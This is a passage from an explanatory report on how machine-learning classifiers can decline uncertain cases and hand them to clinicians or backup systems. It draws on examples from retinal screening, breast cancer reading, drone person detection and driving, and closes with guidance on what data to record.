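An older objection concerns errors that all models share. Hoarau discusses work that splits epistemic uncertainty into a variance, which ensembles can measure, and a bias, which is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. That work's argument is that current estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete, because nobody can compute the bias without knowing the true probabilities. Hoarau considers the two positions complementary, because one can still check whether predictions are right on average among inputs that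 receive the same output. This is a reasonable answer for familiar data, where labelled examples are available, but it does not help when all five networks in an ensemble mistake a new disease for pneumonia.

### What a tester can claim

Testers can use statistics to extend results on familiar inputs to future ones because both come from the same source. Unfamiliar inputs have no such source. In medical imaging, they can include scans of children, images from new scanners, upside-down images and diseases nobody has described, and no one knows how often each will occur. A test on 10,000 photographs of textures measures performance on textures, and its result cannot be extended statistically to other kinds of unfamiliar input.

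Testing on more collections helps, but it cannot show that a detector will catch every unfamiliar input. Any detector that accepts some inputs will also accept an unfamiliar input with the same features as one of them. Different collections can also favour different methods. In *probly*, the Laplace approximation scored higher than the deep ensemble on textures (0.842 to 0.825) but lower on plants and animals (0.799 to 0.815). A single ranking of detectors would need weights for the two collections, and no benchmark can determine those weights for a particular hospital.

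A tester can still support several narrower claims:

- The false alarm rate and the selective risk on familiar inputs, with confidence limits, since a representative sample is available.
- The miss rate for a named kind of unfamiliar input. If a detector catches all of 300 random X-rays from a scanner that was absent from its training and tuning data, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of X-rays from that scanner.
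- A comparison between two estimators on the same networks and the same inputs, including near misses.
- A failure. One common disease that the detector regularly accepts is enough to disprove a general claim that it recognises unfamiliar inputs.

Engineers can make the second claim more useful by choosing the kinds of input from a list of plausible hazards. They might leave one disease at a time out of the training data, retrain the network and measure how often it accepts cases of that disease. They should set the threshold using different kinds of unfamiliar input from those in the final test, because Li and colleagues found that thresholds tuned on one kind worked less well on another. If the miss rate varies widely between omitted diseases, the average is a poor guide to how the network will handle a disease nobody thought to include, and the worst result is safer to plan with.

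## Handing declined cases to a person or a backup system

Declining to answer prevents harm only if a person or a backup system can take over in time and do better than the classifier. People often find the declined cases difficult too, and seeing the classifier's uncertainty does not reliably improve their decisions. A backup system can take over faster than a person, but only where there is a safe action for engineers to program.

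### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were trying out a Google network to screen people with diabetes for retinopathy. Previously, nurses emailed photographs to eye specialists elsewhere. Beede and colleagues report that if a photograph looked normal to the nurse, the result typically took one to two weeks. The network could return a result in less than ten minutes.

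Google's medical AI had learned from high-quality scans, and its designers made it reject photographs below a quality threshold. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, it rejected more than a fifth of the images, because nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs, and some nurses believed the rejected photographs showed no disease.

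In the trial of IDx-DR described earlier, only about 4% of participants got no result. That is a share of participants, while the Thai figure is a share of images, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, a clinic should not assume that its own coverage will match a trial's.

Specialists must also have time to see the patients referred to them. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and aimed to screen 60% of them, or 2.7 million people, each year. If one in five of those screened were referred because of a poor photograph, each specialist would have about 2,700 extra patients a year.

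Google later changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed the rejected images and the patient's records before deciding on a referral. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* reports that this reduced unnecessary travel and missed work. In the accuracy study that ran alongside the interviews, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, specialists reviewed every image, including those the network had graded. Reviewing every image protects patients from the network's confident errors but saves no specialist time, so a clinic that buys such software to save time will want to end the full review.

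### Cases that are hard for people too

In the earlier example, a classifier would have made 500 errors on 10,000 X-rays, but it declined 1,000 of them, including 300 it would have got wrong. If a radiologist reads the declined X-rays with 95% accuracy, 50 are misread and total errors fall from 500 to 250. But if the declined X-rays are hard for everyone and the radiologist gets only 80% right, 200 are misread and the total falls only to 400.

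This also changes the threshold. In the earlier calculation, each referral had a penalty of 5 and each wrong diagnosis a penalty of 100. If the radiologist is wrong on 20% of the referred cases, the expected penalty for a referral is 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 25, and the classifier should answer whenever its probability of being right is above 0.75 instead of 0.95.

Cases that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of Barrett's oesophagus (an abnormal lining of the gullet), looked at cases in which wrong AI advice led examiners to change their decisions for the worse. The examiners had been less confident about these cases, and the AI's own assessment was often unstable. This overlap is to be expected where the uncertainty is aleatoric, but a specialist may do much better than the classifier where it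 is epistemic.

### Learning when to defer

A reject option compares the classifier's confidence with a fixed threshold. Learning to defer compares the classifier with the person who would take over. In its simplest form, the rule is to defer a case with confidence score $s$ when

$$P(\text{clinician right} \mid s) > P(\text{AI right} \mid s)$$

Suppose that when the AI's confidence is 0.75, it is right in 75% of cases and clinicians are right in 70%. When its confidence is 0.90, it is right in 90% and clinicians in 97%. The AI should then keep the lower-confidence cases and pass the higher-confidence ones to clinicians, which no single confidence threshold can do.

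*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, CoDoC. It learns from past cases for which the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis are known. It does not need the images, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product without access to the network inside. Compared with a British breast cancer screening programme in which two readers examine each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives with the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

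Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as hypothetical. The clinicians' opinions came from records of ordinary work, where they saw easy and hard scans together. Nobody measured how well they would read or stay attentive if software sent them only the scans it could not handle. CoDoC also relies on the network's score, so it has no special protection against a new disease that the network scores like a familiar one.

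### Showing people the uncertainty

A hospital can instead have a person decide every case while seeing the classifier's answer and some measure of its uncertainty. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested this in a randomised trial with 450 members of the public. Each participant either named an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in an online comment, or classified a name in a sentence. One group had no help, another saw the model's three most likely classes, and a third saw a conformal set. Both kinds of set came with the same stated chance of containing the right answer.

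Participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with three-class sets on all three tasks, with medium effect sizes of 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three-class sets. Conformal sets were also smaller on average, so the trial cannot separate the effect of information about uncertainty from that of having fewer options. Participants were clearly faster with conformal sets only on the task with names.

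| Task | Accuracy of the model alone | Average size of conformal set | People with conformal sets, compared with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | More accurate |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | Less accurate |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | Less accurate |

On two of the three tasks, the model alone would have made fewer errors than a person given its advice. The sets helped most when they contained a single class, which is when a classifier with a reject option would have answered anyway. Participants without help also did worse on the cases that got large sets. Cresswell and colleagues add that the model's advice tended to make people less accurate on several kinds of object it recognised poorly.

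Studies disagree on whether displaying an AI's confidence improves people's decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but did not make better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which diagnoses were more accurate when the AI's help included confidence scores. In that paper's own question-answering experiment, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers.

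Uncertainty displays affect users' confidence and trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain, by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that a network had drawn on spinal scans. With uncertainty displayed, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and the average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. This is an improvement only if the physicians still caught the network's errors, which trust ratings and review times don't measure.

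Showing uncertainty scores to a doctor works worst when the network is wrong but its uncertainty is low, because the low score discourages the doctor from looking harder. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw a network's classifications of blood cells with uncertainty scores. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses, including some predictions with low uncertainty and some with high uncertainty. The study had five experts and no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the scores reduced or increased over-reliance.

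Doctors can also ignore good advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 experiment, dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in only 10% of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong at first and the AI was right. They kept their own answer in 86% of the 569 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reached 49.8% accuracy after seeing the answers of an AI that the researchers had described as about 76% accurate. They would presumably have done better by copying every answer. Explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians, AI support as a whole also raised confidence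 but not accuracy.

Another difficulty with prediction sets is that a doctor who sees "pneumonia or tuberculosis" does not know how likely each is. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use such a set is not fully defined, even in theory. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, a study of cervical cell images, sets from three conformal methods reliably contained the true class but often included classes that experts thought unlikely. A hospital therefore has to measure how many decisions its own staff get right with a display of prediction sets before counting it as a safeguard.

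### A simple monitor and a safe function

Where no person can react in time, a second piece of software has to take over. Runtime assurance is a design with four parts: a complex function that engineers cannot fully verify, a monitor, a switch, and a simpler recovery function. When the monitor detects that the system has passed a limit, the switch gives control to the recovery function. Engineers still have to verify the monitor, switch, and recovery function, but they can use conventional methods if those parts are simple enough. The aviation standard ASTM F3269-21 describes this design.

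Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, mention a network that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre of a runway. Position sensors can measure how far the aircraft has strayed without relying on the network's output. The deviation that triggers the recovery function must leave enough room to recover. If the aircraft drifts sideways at 1 metre per second and the recovery function needs 4 seconds to stop the drift, it has to take over at least 4 metres before the edge.

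A classifier rarely has such an independent check on its output. If a network finds no person on a landing pad, an altimeter or position signal can't show that it missed someone. Torens and colleagues, of the German Aerospace Center, therefore monitored the network's inputs.

### Flight tests of a person detector

Their network looked for people on the landing pad of a future air taxi, so that the aircraft could abort a landing if someone was in the way. They flew it on a six-rotor drone at Cochstedt airport in October 2022, with mannequins in place of people. From the training data and their own judgement, they set an operational design domain for the network:

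| Condition | Accepted range | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 20 to 50 m | People look smaller from higher up |
| Speed | Up to 10 m/s | Fast flight blurs the picture |
| Camera angle | Within 10 degrees of straight down | People look different from the side |
| Position | Inside set boundaries on the airfield | The background stays familiar |

A second monitor computed four properties of each image, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

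- Brightness is the average grey level.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour, which haze reduces.
- Entropy measures how varied the grey levels are, and is low when contrast is low.
- The edge value is the share of pixels where brightness changes sharply.

The engineers could apply fixed limits to these four values or compare them with the values in the training images. For the comparison, they used the Mahalanobis distance described earlier, but calculated it from the four values instead of a network's features.

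The drone recorded 6,993 images over 12 flights, and the researchers labelled a random sample of 587. Across all conditions, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. On images taken within the limits for altitude, speed and camera angle, it found 87%, and 96% of its detections were correct.

The gain was large partly because half the flights deliberately broke a limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. Even with every condition in range, the network missed 13% of the mannequins. An air taxi could examine many images while hovering, but this would probably help less than if the misses were random, because a person who is hard to see in one image will probably be hard to see in the next.

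On the last flight, the researchers put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, so checks on all three can miss a fault that spoils the picture. The edge value, however, was never above 0.01 with the tape and never below 0.1 without it, so any limit in between would have separated the two groups perfectly. This is a strong result, but it covers only one heavy, artificial blur.

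The monitor was not yet linked to the autopilot. It marked the video for an operator on the ground. Under the planned design, a pilot would serve as the recovery function and would see a warning light and a count of the images outside the domain in the last 30 seconds. If the monitor were linked to the controls, it could switch the detector off and on several times a second while the drone hovered at the 50-metre limit. Engineers can avoid this by setting two limits, for example switching the detector off above 50 metres and on again only below 45.

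### Readable checks and learned scores

An altitude limit is easy to understand and test. An engineer can trace it to a requirement, an inspector can check the sensor, and a pilot who sees "altitude out of range" knows that descending may fix it. The sensor also works independently of the network, so the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Limits like these fit EASA's objective of monitoring inputs and supply some of the traceable evidence that networks lack.

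But a sharp, bright image of a person under a large umbrella, taken from 40 metres, would pass every check in the flight tests, like the unfamiliar vehicle on the runway earlier. Ensembles and feature distances might flag the umbrella because they respond to the content of the image. They might also miss it, and a pilot wouldn't know what to do with a warning that the distance is 31.4. These methods and the readable limits catch different failures, so it makes sense to use both. The limits would be the part of the safety case that an approver can inspect directly.

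### Safe ways to decline

In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues treat the classifier as one component of a larger system, which must handle the cases the classifier declines. A fail-controlled classifier can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline to answer, and ideally it declines exactly when it would have been wrong. They describe five ways to build one: have the classifier compute its own trust score, use a timer to flag unusually fast or slow runs, use a separate component to check the inputs, use one to check the outputs, or combine several checks in a wrapper.

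Two measures show how well the arrangement works: the share of refusals that prevent an error, and the share of all errors that are removed. In the X-ray example, 300 of the 1,000 refusals prevented an error (30%), which removed 300 of the 500 errors (60%). The table shows three results, in percentages, from experiments in which some test data were of kinds absent from training.

| Data and classifier | Errors before | Errors after | Cases declined | Useful refusals |
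|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control system faults, XGBoost | 12.6 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 99 |
| Network attacks, random forest | 12.3 | 2.3 | 24.5 | 41 |
| Photographs, AlexNet | 40.8 | 13.9 | 52.4 | 51 |

The first result is almost ideal, but it comes from sensor records and a classifier built from decision trees. On the photographs, the deep network declined more than half of the cases and still misclassified 29% of the rest. Zoppi and colleagues found no design that worked best everywhere.

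How a system can handle a declined case depends on where it is used. A clinic can ask the patient to wait, which is usually safe but can be a burden, as it was for the Thai patients. On railways, equipment that stops responding commonly triggers a safe state in which the component stops. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so another function has to keep it flying.

A car can stop when its classifier declines a case, but it needs enough distance. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second can first read a stop sign from 100 metres away. With the braking limits of the Uber car, it needs about 42 metres to stop, which leaves 58 metres, or 2.9 seconds. At 15 images per second, the classifier can decline about 43 images in a row before the car must brake. A pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead is already within the stopping distance. If the car hands over to a driver who needs 5 seconds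 to take control, it travels 100 metres in that time.

Stopping can also be dangerous. Hard braking on a motorway risks a collision from behind, and pulling over made the Cruise accident worse. The right response depends on what surrounds the car, which the same uncertain perception system may have to judge. Gentle early slowing and a separate emergency brake can add some safety margin. Both might have helped in Tempe.

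### What to record

Thresholds set before a system enters service rest on guesses about the inputs, the staff and the backup. EASA's guidance, as Torens and colleagues quote it, asks applicants to record the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. To revise a threshold, engineers need at least the following for each case:

- the input, or a way to retrieve it, with its source, such as the scanner or camera
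- every uncertainty score and monitor reading, including those for accepted cases
- the threshold and software version in force, and which check caused a refusal
- who or what took over, how long that took, and the answer given
- the correct answer, once someone knows it

If a person sees the classifier's advice, the record should include their answers from before and after they saw it. Without both, a hospital cannot tell whether the advice leads doctors to fix mistakes or to make new ones.

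Declined cases already get a second look, so a hospital can soon estimate how many refusals were useful. Errors among the accepted cases stay hidden unless someone looks for them, so the hospital should have specialists check a random sample of those cases without seeing the classifier's answer. In the X-ray example, a sample of 450 from the 9,000 accepted cases would contain about 10 errors.

Suppose 45 of those 450 cases have a confidence between 0.95 and 0.96, and these 45 include 6 of the 10 errors. Each sampled case represents 20 accepted ones, so raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.96 would send about 900 more X-rays to the radiologists and remove about 120 errors from the classifier's answers. The hospital can then check its records to see whether the radiologists have time for the extra X-rays and how often they are right on similar cases.
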